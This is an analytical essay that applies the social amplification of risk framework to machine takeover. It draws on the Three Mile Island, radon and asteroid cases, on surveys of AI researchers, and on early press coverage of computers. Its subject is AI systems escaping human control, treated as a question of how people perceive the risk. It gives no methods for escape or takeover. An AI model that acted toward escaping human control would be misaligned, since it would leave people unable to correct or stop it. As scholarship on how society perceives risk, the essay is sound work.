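# Social amplification and attenuation of the risk of machine takeover

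## How the social amplification framework works

Machine takeover is the scenario in which intelligent machines escape human control and come to dominate or destroy humanity. The idea is older than the electronic computer. For most of its history, few scientists, officials or journalists treated it as a danger that called for action, but many more have since about 2014. The social amplification of risk framework is one tool for studying such changes. It describes how scientists, agencies, news media, campaigners and friends strengthen or weaken warnings about a hazard as they pass them on, and how the public's response has further consequences.

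The framework comes from research on how people perceive risk. The geographer Roger Kasperson and seven co-authors, most of them at Clark University in Massachusetts or at Decision Research, a private firm in Oregon, published it in 1988. Researchers still use it, as Bryce (2025) does in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, a study of two decades of American risk news.

### The puzzle, and the nuclear waste behind it

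Engineers and regulators usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. By that measure, an accident with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people is as bad as a hazard that kills one person every year. Most people judge the two differently because they also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can do anything about it, how familiar it is and whether it could kill many people at once.

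In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why experts and the public judge risks differently. Some accidents that experts rated as minor had caused public alarm and enormous costs, while the public took little interest in smoking, driving without a seat belt, radioactive radon gas in houses, or aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen found in peanut butter. Psychologists explained such mismatches by habits of individual thought, anthropologists by culture, and researchers who studied technological controversies by conflicts between interested parties. Kasperson and colleagues thought each explanation was partly right and proposed a framework to combine them.

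They also had a practical problem in mind. The Nevada Nuclear Waste Project Office, a state agency, helped pay for the work. The paper was submitted in October 1987 and revised in January 1988. Between those dates, on 22 December, Congress authorized the Department of Energy to study Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a possible site for a high-level radioactive waste repository 2,000 feet underground, as *Nevada's predicament* recounts. Besides radiation, the state also feared economic harm. In *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*, Slovic, Layman and colleagues examined whether tourists, retired people and businesses would avoid Las Vegas after even a minor mishap at the site.

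Nevada opposed the repository, so its officials had an obvious use for a theory in which a technically small accident does large damage. That does not make the theory wrong, but it may help explain why the 1988 paper covers the strengthening of risk signals in detail and their weakening in only a few lines. Kasperson and colleagues sometimes use "amplification" for both. It is clearer to use "amplification" only for the strengthening of a signal, or of the response to it, and "attenuation" for the weakening.

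### Signals and stations

The amplification metaphor comes from communications theory, in which a source sends signals through intermediate transmitters to a receiver. In the study of risk, a signal is any message, event or image that gives people information about a danger. Kasperson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of content in a message, using a report on air pollution as their example. The factual content is that a plant emits so many milligrams a day and that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the measurement. The inferential content is the conclusion that the emission threatens health. The value-related content is a judgement against some standard, such as that the emission exceeds the legal limit. The symbolic content is the imagery attached to the message, such as "big business" or "the military-industrial complex".

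Each kind of content offers a way to change the message. People tend to believe a fact more firmly when several sources repeat it. A long account of the reasoning can distract them from a weak assumption, and an appeal to a value they cherish makes them more willing to accept weak evidence. A famous source can make up for a trivial message, at least for a while. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful method, but they offered no measurements to support this.

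The people and organizations that do the changing are the stations. A station receives signals, alters them and passes them on, which gives it two chances to alter a message: once in taking it in and once in retelling it. The 1988 list has seven kinds:

- the scientist who assesses the risk and communicates the assessment
- the institution that manages the risk
- the news media
- activist organizations
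- opinion leaders within social groups
- personal networks of peers
- public agencies

Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, kept the list of stations but added social media to the press and broadcasters, and influencers to the opinion leaders. Each private person who hears a warning is also a station. *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors*, a study of the COVID-19 outbreak, explains that individuals judge a signal by their own values, while institutions judge it by their rules and their members' roles.

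Experts are part of this system and can distort a signal before anyone else hears it. In 1984 the EPA was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was anxious about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were also a significant route. Journalists, politicians and the public therefore heard from the start about the cancer risk from food and water but not from air.

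What happens inside a station is, on the 1988 account, a sequence of seven steps:

1. Filtering: people take in only a fraction of the signals that reach them.
2. Decoding: they work out what a signal means.
3. Processing: they draw inferences, often with mental shortcuts.
4. Valuing: they attach social values to the information and conclude what managers or governments ought to do.
5. Checking: they compare their interpretation with that of their cultural and peer groups.
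6. Intending: they resolve to tolerate the risk, or to act against it or against whoever manages it.
7. Acting: alone or with others, they accept, ignore, tolerate or change the risk.

Kasperson and colleagues offered this list of steps as a hypothesis, and researchers have never agreed on the number. The 2022 review lists five, and *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* lists eight. The safest reading is that the steps are a set of places where a message can gain or lose force.

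### From information to response

People learn about some hazards from direct experience. Living through a tornado can alarm them, and years of uneventful driving can reassure them. When they have no direct experience of a hazard, they depend on other people and the media for information, and four attributes of that information matter.

Four attributes of information about a hazard can amplify public concern. The first is volume. Heavy coverage can raise concern whether or not it is accurate, because repetition draws attention away from other problems and reminds people of past failures. Balanced coverage may not help, since reassuring statements do not reliably cancel frightening ones. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. The second attribute is dispute. When experts disagree in public, listeners come to doubt that anyone understands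 the hazard, and officials lose credibility. The third, dramatization, makes a danger easier to picture and remember. The fourth is symbolic connotation, the associations that particular words carry, such as those of "dump" for a waste site or the mushroom cloud that people associate with nuclear energy.

Kasperson and colleagues wrote that disputes among experts probably raise concern if the public already fears the risk. They did not say what happens when the public has no such fear. People who find a danger far-fetched might take such disputes as a reason to ignore it, and that possibility matters a good deal for machine takeover.

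The 1988 paper gives four pathways by which information then produces a response. First, people use heuristics (rules of thumb) and values to decide which of many risks deserve their attention. Second, social groups take up a risk in their politics, after which members defend their side's position against new evidence. The third pathway is signal value, which is how much an event seems to reveal about future dangers, regardless of the harm it did. A train crash that kills many people may cause little stir beyond the victims' families, because trains are familiar, but a small mishap in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a great stir, because people take it as evidence that nobody has the system under control. Resignations and official statements can also have signal value. If regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience, the public may infer that managers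 are hiding something. An official statement that a pollutant poses very little risk compared with other hazards can lead people to think the managers do not care.

Stigma is the fourth pathway. Names such as Love Canal, the American neighbourhood notorious for its toxic waste, call up images so bad that people avoid the places. Kasperson and colleagues expected people to avoid some technologies in the same way.

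Ripple effects are the secondary consequences of a response to risk, such as new rules, lost sales, higher insurance costs, distrust of institutions, and opposition to other technologies. Kasperson and colleagues compare them to the rings from a stone dropped in a pond, which reach the victims first, then the company or agency responsible, and sometimes a whole industry. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French makers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. People notice these effects and react to them, which starts another round. *Social amplification of risk*, a Clark University study of 128 hazard events, concluded that these processes substantially shape the size of the eventual impacts. Attenuation also has ripple effects, but they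 are harder to see because they consist of precautions that nobody took.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant and part of its core melted. The accident was a risk event, meaning an occurrence that demonstrates a risk. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone.

During the accident, a report spread that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days, blow the top off the vessel and scatter radioactive material. The report was wrong but dramatic, and very heavy news coverage spread it around the world. The sociologist Allan Mazur argued that the sheer quantity of this coverage defined the issue. The plant's cooling towers became a lasting symbol.

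The people who heard the news were already inclined to believe the worst. In *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy*, the journalist Cristine Russell (1988) describes a Decision Research comparison of how four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and college students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while businessmen ranked it eighth and technical experts twentieth. The industry had also assured the public that an accident was impossible. The accident therefore had high signal value, since it seemed to show that the industry either did not understand its own machines or had not been candid about them.

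The accident then had ripple effects. It devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition, and less use of reactors around the world. Kasperson and colleagues thought it might even have increased unease about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. It also affected the physical risk itself, because operators worldwide shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and those are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

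This account fits the framework closely, as expected, because the framework's creators had the accident in mind when they built it in 1988. It is weaker as evidence that the accident caused the decline that followed. American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, partly because of cost and slowing demand for electricity, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

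### Radon in the home

Radon is a radioactive gas that forms as uranium in soil and rock decays. It seeps into houses and raises the risk of lung cancer. In 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at a nuclear power plant in Limerick, Pennsylvania, set off a radiation detector at work. According to a reference article from EBSCO, investigators found radon in his home at 650 times the normal level.

The factual signal about radon was strong. By 1986, official estimates attributed 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year in the United States to it. The EPA's 2003 estimate was 21,000 deaths a year (range 8,000 to 45,000), according to *The Business Case* from AARST, the radon industry's trade association. Smoking is a significant factor in most of these deaths, but the EPA's *What about the NPR Story on Radon?* counts 3,000 non-smokers among them each year. Some commentators tried to dramatize the risk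 by likening the radiation in certain houses to a Three Mile Island accident in the neighbourhood once a week.

*Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* (Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz, 1987) found that apathy was the most common response in New Jersey, a state with a serious radon problem. The state government was one of the stations that weakened the signal. According to *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989), officials feared a panic. The environment department opened a telephone hotline and sent speakers to public meetings when local authorities asked for them, but it sent nothing directly to residents of the areas at risk. The EPA fact sheets that callers could request omitted the risk at different radon levels and the level at which householders should act.

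Better information might not have been enough, though. The same study surveyed 141 householders who had found high radon levels in their homes and asked the state for a second test. They were unusually interested in radon and answered 85% of a factual quiz correctly. Yet the distress they reported was barely correlated with the radon level in their basements (0.10, not statistically significant), and excessive optimism was more common than overreaction. *Optimistic biases in public perceptions of the risk from radon* found that householders who had not tested generally believed their own risk was lower than their neighbours'. Here the householders, the last station in the chain, received the signal intact and then weakened it.

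The best evidence that public reaction depended on more than the size of the hazard comes from a second radon dispute in the same state. New Jersey officials planned to mix soil containing radon-emitting industrial waste from an old luminous-paint factory with ordinary earth and dump it in an abandoned quarry near the town of Vernon. State experts considered the risk insignificant, but residents threatened civil disobedience and stopped the plan. Peter Sandman, who ran the environmental communication research program at Rutgers University, told Russell that nobody was to blame for the gas in people's basements, saying, "It's God's radon." The landfill had an obvious culprit, who had not asked anyone's permission. The comparison is not controlled, because the quarry also threatened one small community with a risk its residents had not chosen, and they could make the government remove it at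 no cost to them.

Attenuation of this kind can last. Vázquez-Herrero, García-Orosa and López-García (2025), in *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*, surveyed 1,985 adults in Spain in 2023. Only 31% recalled ever getting information about radon from the media, and 39% knew that it is the second leading cause of lung cancer, after tobacco. They again point to radon's reputation as a natural hazard that is nobody's fault.

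### Machine takeover as a risk signal

Machine takeover differs from both of these hazards. In a takeover, machines hold the power and humans can no longer correct them or switch them off. The term excludes harms that leave people in charge, however damaging, such as a government using software to spy on its citizens or a company replacing its clerks with a program. The machines need not hate anyone or be conscious, and humanity need not die out. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) records the usual understanding of existential risk, which includes both humanity's extinction and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless would fall under the second description.

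Histories of the idea of machine takeover often cite four early warnings. The writer Samuel Butler argued in the newspaper article "Darwin among the Machines" (1863) that machines were evolving so fast that they would one day rule over people. The mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon surpass humans, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. He said the first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided that it was docile enough to remain under control.

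In the framework's terms, these warnings rested almost entirely on inference. Three of the four came from eminent scientists, which should have helped. None was based on a risk event, and nobody could point to one until recent incidents with AI systems. Nobody had direct experience of the danger, so the public's idea of it depended on what the stations passed on. There was also no agreed estimate of its size. Radon counts as a case of attenuation because the public is less concerned about it than experts think it should be. Without an expert baseline, the term "attenuation" is harder to apply, and critics have raised this objection to the framework more generally.

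In this history, the framework treats computer makers, journalists, AI researchers and their funders as stations that damped the warning between the 1940s and 2014, because they passed on little of it or did so in a form that was easy to dismiss. It treats scientists, company heads, campaigners and the press as amplifying the warning after 2014. Some of them have described their task in almost those words. Martin Rees, the astronomer who wrote the preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, urges scientists to enlist "charismatic individuals and the media to amplify their voices" about extreme threats. He also wants scientists to help governments decide which frightening scenarios to dismiss as science fiction.

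A station amplifies a risk signal when it passes the signal on stronger than it received it, and attenuates the signal when it passes it on weaker. Neither term implies that anyone exaggerated the risk or covered it up. Supporting a claim of either requires evidence that a station received a signal at one strength and passed it on at another. Low concern about machine takeover in 1965 does not by itself show attenuation, since the computers of that year could not have taken over anything. High concern today is not enough to show amplification, because the machines have changed as well as the stations.

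## What attenuation means when nobody knows the size of the risk

The researchers who built the framework studied hazards whose physical harm people could count or at least estimate. *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) tested the framework's main claims on 108 hazard events, almost all of them in North America between 1976 and 1987. A physicist, a chemist and a geographer at Clark University agreed on scores from 1 to 9 for the number of people each event exposed, the number it hurt, the area it affected and the property it damaged. The team counted the news stories about each event and asked University of Oregon students how they judged it and what they would do about it. Twelve specialists rated each event's political and economic impact.

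Casualties had little correlation with the students' perceptions or intentions. Media coverage mattered more. In the team's model, an event one standard deviation above average in coverage tended to be about a third of a standard deviation above average in impact. Burns and colleagues could notice that public response did not follow casualties only because they had casualty figures. Nobody could have compiled such figures for machine takeover, because there were no events to list.

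### Two standards in the 1988 paper

Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that "there is no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk". In their view, the social response is part of the risk. If a small radiation leak ruins a region's economy, a full account of the leak's effects includes that ruin. They called amplification a corrective because it can bring a narrow technical assessment closer to the full damage.

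Two pages earlier, though, they had explained attenuation in a way that requires a correct figure, or at least a better one. Their examples were hazards they called well documented and significant, such as radon and smoking. They warned of the harm that comes from "underestimation and underresponse", but a quantity can be underestimated only if it has a right value. They also located both amplification and attenuation in the gap between expert and public assessments.

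The two passages can be reconciled for radon. Everyone can agree that the estimated number of lung cancers matters, and that people who ignore it will die in larger numbers, even if it is not the whole of the risk. For machine takeover, there was no part of the risthat everyone agreed on in this way.

Using the 1988 paper's communications metaphor, we can also measure attenuation against the incoming signal, but this can conflict with measuring it against expert opinion. If a scientist makes a wild claim and a newspaper tones it down, the newspaper has attenuated the signal, but it may also have moved its readers closer to what most experts believe.

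### What the critics objected to

The issue of *Risk Analysis* that carried the framework also carried two critical commentaries. *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012) summarizes the first, Rayner's *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity* (1988), as arguing that the electronic metaphor places the signal outside society, as though the true size of a hazard arrived from elsewhere and people then garbled it. That is hard to accept where experts are lacking or disagree. In the other commentary, Arie Rip worried that officials who believe the public has amplified a risk will concentrate on correcting the public, when the mistake may be in the expert assessment. The psychologist Anders af Wåhlberg added in 2001 that the framework was too general to yield new insights, which is a complaint about testing more than about baselines.

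In *It was like the Titanic*, a 2019 essay from the James Hutton Institute, a risk researcher asked whether an amplified risk is louder or riskier. If it is louder, a researcher counting mentions of "Zika" on Twitter during an outbreak has to decide how many are too many, and the framework offers no way to do so. If it is riskier, then attenuation would make a risk riskier too, because a danger that people ignore also does more damage. The essayist's example was Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. Nobody would say the building was less dangerous while the public was paying no attention to it.

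The same essay contains a political objection that applies with some force to machine takeover. Calling a risk amplified stigmatizes the people who raise it, and calling it attenuated is a way of demanding action. A historian who writes that the press attenuated the warnings of the 1950s is therefore arguing, perhaps unintentionally, that people should have worried more.

The most radical proposal came from Busby and Duckett (2012), who suggested in *Social risk amplification as an attribution* that amplification is something people attribute to one another when they need to explain why others respond differently. Their evidence came from ten focus groups and thirteen interviews about outbreaks of animal diseases that can infect humans. The 73 participants included farmers, vets, virologists, officials, journalists, retired people and mothers of young children.

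Busby and Onggo, who based a computer model on the same fieldwork, had expected experts to accuse lay people of exaggerating or underplaying the danger. They had also expected lay people to use official statements to correct their first impressions, but found no evidence that anyone did. One group thought the 2007 outbreak of avian influenza at Holton, in England, was a serious risk and explained the official reassurance as a conspiracy between industry and government. Some participants said the media sensationalized such outbreaks, while others, particularly virologists, said the media played them down out of scientific ignorance. People had been making these accusations long before 1988. The participants' stock phrases in *Social risk amplification as an attribution* include "crying wolf", "scare-mongering" and "jumping on the bandwagon".

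This approach is attractive for the debate over machine takeover, where the parties have accused each other of amplifying or attenuating the risk. But if attenuation is only an accusation, the term can't describe an actual omission, such as what New Jersey left out of the radon fact sheets it gave callers, which anyone can check. Busby and Onggo accept that beliefs about risk produce behaviour that outsiders can observe, and that large differences in belief deserve study whether or not anyone knows who is right. In their model, two groups who each suspect the other of distortion end up much further apart than they would otherwise, and some of the anxiety persists indefinitely after the outbreak.

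The framework's originators have replied to this criticism more than once. In a review published in 2003, Roger and Jeanne Kasperson, Nick Pidgeon and Paul Slovic denied that they had ever treated the expert baseline as always superior. They described risk as partly an objective property of a hazard and partly a social construct. That position is reasonable in general, but it doesn't explain how to separate the two parts in a particular case. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues credited Busby, Duckett and others with addressing the criticism. Yet the same review says attenuation happens to hazards that experts judge to be more serious but that receive comparatively little attention. They seem to want to give the relativist answer while still using expert judgment as the yardstick.

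They also report Cantor and colleagues' study of the American opioid crisis. The framework helped explain why the public response was muted before 2011, but it could not determine whether society's responses were appropriate. Officials could at least count opioid deaths, so the framework cannot be expected to do better with machine takeover, which has caused no deaths.

### Testing a claim of attenuation

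Someone who says that a risk was attenuated may be comparing the response with any of several things. It helps to give the comparisons names:

- The signal test compares what a station passed on with what it received.
- The expert test compares public or official concern with the judgement of specialists at the time.
- The hindsight test compares that concern with what later happened.

The claim that concern about machine takeover was attenuated before 2014 then breaks down into premises:

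1. A signal existed and reached the stations in question.
2. The stations passed it on in a weaker form, or did not pass it on.
3. The resulting response was lower than the evidence warranted.

The signal test is enough for the first two premises, and it doesn't require knowing how large the risk was. Experimenters can run it under controlled conditions. In a study that the 2022 review describes, Moussaïd and colleagues passed information about a risk along chains of ten people and found that the messages became shorter, less accurate and more unlike one another. Historians don't have that control, and a warning's strength is harder to measure than its length, since a newspaper may give a warning more space while making it sound sillier. Still, two readers who have both the warning and the printed story can argue usefully about the difference.

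The signal test cannot show that the weakening was a mistake. An editor who declines to print a false alarm has attenuated it, and the readers are better off. The word "attenuation" usually implies criticism, but that criticism is justified only if the third premise also holds. Establishing that premise requires either the expert test or the hindsight test.

Hindsight is a good way to identify attenuation for some hazards. The Hutton essayist observed that people agreed only after the Grenfell Tower fire that the risk there had gone unnoticed. Hindsight works badly for machine takeover. If a takeover happens, there may be nobody able to write the history. If none happens, its absence is surprisingly weak evidence about who was right. Suppose that in 2000 one expert put the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 1% and another put it at 20%, and that an onlooker found them equally credible. A century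 without a takeover would raise the onlooker's confidence in the first expert only from 50% to about 55%, because both experts had considered a takeover unlikely.

Hindsight is more useful for judging the narrower reasons people gave for dismissing the idea. If someone wrote in 1960 that a computer could never surprise its programmers, later machines can prove that claim wrong even if the size of the larger risk remains unknown.

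In a weaker version of the third premise, a hazard might deserve some inquiry long before it deserves alarm, because inquiry takes few resources. A critic would then need to show only that nobody in 1965 was trying to find out how likely takeover was and that useful work was possible, without having to show that people underrated the probability. Showing that useful work was possible may be hard, because it is far from clear what a research programme on controlling superhuman machines could have studied in 1965, when the machines available could not understand a sentence.

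### What AI researchers say when someone asks

The expert test requires experts who broadly agree. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that in 2016, 2022 and 2023 polled people who had published at leading AI conferences. It received 352, 738 and 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% to 21%. One question described machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median answer for the worst category was 5% each time.

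In 2022 AI Impacts asked one group of respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median was 5%. That is an enormous risk by the standards of people who regulate reactors or dams, and if the estimate were sound, almost any level of public concern before 2014 would count as attenuated. But there are reasons to be cautious about it. Another group, asked for the probability that this would happen through human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though the second outcome is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely. The groups were different and fairly small, so the discrepancy may be due to chance, but an engineer's estimates of pump failure would not conflict in this way. The respondents are also experts in building AI systems, which does not make them experts in forecasting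 the effects of those systems over decades.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported very different results in late 2025. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%.

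Adding the most closely related categories, which are alignment and control (4.0%), the development of advanced AI (2.0%) and loss of human agency (1.0%), brings the total to at most 10.4%, because one answer could fall under several categories. That maximum is about the same as the share for malicious use. The comparison therefore depends heavily on where the coders drew the boundaries between categories, and Karanam acknowledges that the coding involved subjective judgement.

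Karanam presents the result as a corrective to headlines about extinction, and it does correct the impression that most researchers think about little else. It is still compatible with the AI Impacts findings, because the London team asked which worry came first and did not ask for a probability. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still answer "misinformation", because she is sure misinformation is happening now.

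An older survey shows how easily such figures change when they are retold. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports that one-third of the AI experts surveyed a decade earlier by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom considered the arrival of superintelligence bad or extremely bad. Müller and Bostrom themselves reported that their respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The later paper turned the probability a typical expert gave to a bad outcome into the share of experts who were pessimists. In the framework's terms, a scholarly station altered a signal, presumably unintentionally.

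Brauner and colleagues' own survey also complicates the expert test. They compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each participant rated 15 short scenarios chosen at random from a set of 71, which included AI considering humans a threat. Across the scenarios, the experts thought the developments more probable than the public did, but saw lower risks and greater benefits. The public's general concern about AI in 2025 therefore looks amplified if these experts are the baseline, while the historical lack of concern about extinction looks attenuated if the baseline is the AI Impacts median.

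The two verdicts concern different questions, so both could be right, but a writer free to choose the survey could reach whichever she preferred. Brauner and colleagues also cite an argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements can amplify awareness of existential risk. Experts would then be influencing public concern as well as supplying the standard it is measured against. All these surveys are recent, so they cannot show what specialists would have answered in 1955 or 1985.

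### Asteroids and the giggle factor

People once found asteroid impacts, like machine takeover, too outlandish to discuss. Astronomers who warned in the 1980s that an asteroid might hit the Earth complained of a "giggle factor", the laughter that the subject provoked among officials and journalists. They had respectable evidence for the danger. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in March 1989 an asteroid several hundred metres across passed within about 700,000 kilometres of the Earth before astronomers discovered it.

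In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study the problem of asteroid impacts. In January 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison published an estimate in *Nature* that an American's lifetime chance of dying from an impact was about 1 in 20,000, roughly the same as that of dying in an air crash. Six months later fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. It reached that target in about 2011, and none of the asteroids it had found was on course to hit the Earth in the coming century.

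All three tests give a meaningful answer here. Officials laughed at a sober warning and so weakened it, which satisfies the signal test. The expert test works because Chapman and Morrison derived their figure from craters and asteroid counts, and other astronomers could check it. Hindsight also helps, because of what the search found rather than because no asteroid struck. The search found most of the large objects and showed that they would miss, so the remaining risk turned out to be much lower than 1 in 20,000. The early warnings were still right, since nobody could have known this without looking.

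People laughed at warnings about machine takeover as they had at warnings about asteroids. This doesn't show that they made the same mistake, as some writers conclude, because people laugh at foolish warnings as well as sound ones. Officials were persuaded to take asteroids seriously by a calculation they could compare with air crashes and by a spectacular event on another planet. The two came six months apart, so it is hard to tell which did more. Before 2014, those who warned about takeover had neither. The 5% figure from AI Impacts is a thousand times larger than the asteroid figure, but it is a median of opinions about the distant future, and there is no physical evidence, such as a crater, that could be measured to correct it.

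The asteroid case gives some support to the weaker version of the third premise. Astronomers in the 1980s had a question they could answer with telescopes and a modest sum of money. Anyone making the equivalent claim about machine takeover would have to identify the tools that could answer the corresponding question.

### Hidden hazards

"Hidden Hazards" (1991), an essay by Roger and Jeanne Kasperson, sorts neglected dangers into five types by the reason society fails to notice or act on them. Calling something a hidden hazard presupposes that it is serious, so the classification can show how the danger of takeover would have stayed hidden if it was serious, but not whether it was.

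| Type of hidden hazard | Why society overlooks it | Fit with machine takeover before 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Global elusive | Its effects are slow, diffuse and spread over many countries | Partial |
| Ideological | Shared beliefs play down the harm or play up the benefits | Plausible, but hard to establish |
| Marginal | It falls on people at the edges of society | Poor |
| Amplification-driven | Much of the damage is in secondary effects that ordinary assessments omit | Poor |
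| Value-threatening | Technology changes institutions and values faster than society can adapt | Poor until late in the period |

Takeover fits the marginal type poorly because it would strike the people in charge along with everyone else. That should have made it easier to notice than, say, a pesticide that poisons migrant farm workers. It is not an amplification-driven hazard either, since its main harm would be direct. By value-threatening hazards, the Kaspersons had in mind technologies that develop so fast they overwhelm institutions, but for most of the period AI moved slowly and touched few people's lives.

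Takeover is closer to the global elusive type. Schweizer and colleagues, whose work the 2022 review summarizes, found that people tend to play down systemic risks, meaning those that spread through connected systems. Such risks feel distant, their course is ambiguous, and people distrust the scientific assessments of them. Takeover also felt distant, and its course was ambiguous. But people could track climate change, a standard example of a slow global hazard, by measuring the rising concentration of carbon dioxide. Before 2014 there was no comparable way to measure how close machines were to moving beyond human control, and people disagreed about whether progress in AI led in that direction at all.

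The ideological type is the easiest to allege without evidence. Someone could claim that faith in progress, or the belief that a computer does only what its programmer tells it, kept people from seeing the danger. An engineer who privately accepted the argument but kept quiet because it reflected badly on the field would be some evidence for this. Without such evidence, calling a belief ideological only expresses disagreement with it, and people who doubt the risk can just as easily make the charge against those who warn of it. Karanam, for example, describes the language of existential risk as having grown out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology".

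### Ignorance, disbelief and silence

Low concern can have causes other than attenuation. The simplest is that nobody sent a signal, or sent one only to a few people. When Turing told a Manchester society in 1951 that machines might take control, he was speaking to the people in the room, and the text was not published in his lifetime. An American newspaper editor who never heard of the talk cannot have weakened its message. He might have heard the gentler version Turing gave on BBC radio that year, but a historian would have to establish that.

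Ignorance is different because the information exists but has not reached the person. A householder who has never heard of radon has not attenuated the risk. Any fault lies with whoever had the information and did not pass it on. So if a survey shows that the public is unaware of a danger, we still do not know which station was responsible, or whether any was.

Reasoned disbelief is the hardest to separate from attenuation. A computer scientist in 1965 might have read Good's argument about an intelligence explosion carefully and concluded that nobody had any idea how to build the first machine in the series. She would have received the signal at full strength and judged the argument weak. If she then left it out of a textbook she wrote, her students would have received no signal from it, and she would count as an attenuating station under the signal test. She would have both disbelieved the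 argument and attenuated the signal, so a history needs to report her judgement separately from its effect on the people downstream.

The way a sceptic restates a claim is often the best clue to whether they disagreed with it or changed it in passing it on. Someone who wrote that Good's intelligence explosion could not begin because no machine could yet improve its own design would have been disagreeing with Good, and could have changed their mind if a machine did so. Someone who wrote that Good was afraid of robots would have been passing on a different message.

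## Computer makers and the press, 1945 to 1975

Most people first learned about the computer from newspapers and magazines, which presented it as a brain. In February 1946 the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a room-sized electronic calculator that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania had built for the Army. The *Boston Herald* called it a "Mechanical Einstein" and the *Los Alamos Times* "a mathematical Frankenstein". Four months later *Mechanix Illustrated* printed a drawing of a human brain with the machine laid over it. ENIAC in fact did arithmetic, faster than anyone had seen it done before.

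In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, the early computer stories had plenty of symbols and factual content about speed, but little inference to connect the two. Readers who came across "Frankenstein" learned that the machine was uncanny, but not why a fast calculator might slip out of anyone's control, which Turing and Wiener were trying to explain.

*Conjoined Twins*, by the historian Thomas Haigh, traces the idea of the computer as a brain to people who worked on computers rather than to journalists. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described the parts of a planned computer as "neurons", "organs" and "memory". Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive and an early leader of the main American computing society, titled his 1949 book, the first popular one on computers, *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. He expected computers to match the human brain and then surpass it. But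 he defined a mechanical brain modestly, as any machine that handles information, moves it from one part to another and has flexible control over the order of its operations. His readers could build one at home from two light bulbs, some relays and one or two paper tape readers.

In 1950 *Time* ran a cover story about a Harvard computer under the title "Can Man Build a Superman?", and a few years later *Collier's* asked "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" According to the historian Nathan Ensmenger, in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, *Fortune* thought that it probably could if you worked in an office, where "office robots" would "eliminate the human element". By then the press had moved from machines that might rival humanity to machines that might take office jobs, which gave many more readers a reason to worry.

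Television producers both amplified and soothed fears of computers. In December 1951 the CBS presenter Edward Murrow "interviewed" Whirlwind, a US Navy computer. He confessed to "considerable trepidation" and asked whether the machine had "a human element". For the presidential election of 1952, CBS used the fame of UNIVAC, a Remington Rand computer. The CBS director of news later wrote that the network had decided to humanize the machine and treat it gently, in case viewers were not ready for too much technology. In the election broadcast, the presenter joked with a teletype in the studio while the computer itself was in Philadelphia.

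With about 5% of the vote counted in the 1952 presidential election, UNIVAC predicted a landslide for Eisenhower. Opinion polls had pointed to a narrow win for his opponent, so the engineers distrusted the prediction and held it back for two hours. It was within four electoral votes of the true figure. This could have had high signal value, since a machine had predicted the result better than the experts and its own operators had overruled it, but the *New York Times* reviewer found UNIVAC "more of a nuisance than a help".

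### IBM's reassurances

IBM, which came to dominate the computer business in the 1950s and 1960s, had more to lose from this imagery than any other firm. According to Ensmenger, it began trying to calm the public in the early 1950s, aiming to show, in a phrase he quotes, that computers were not poised "to take over the world's affairs from the human inhabitants". Most of what historians have found in the campaign concerns employment, though the phrase suggests machine takeover.

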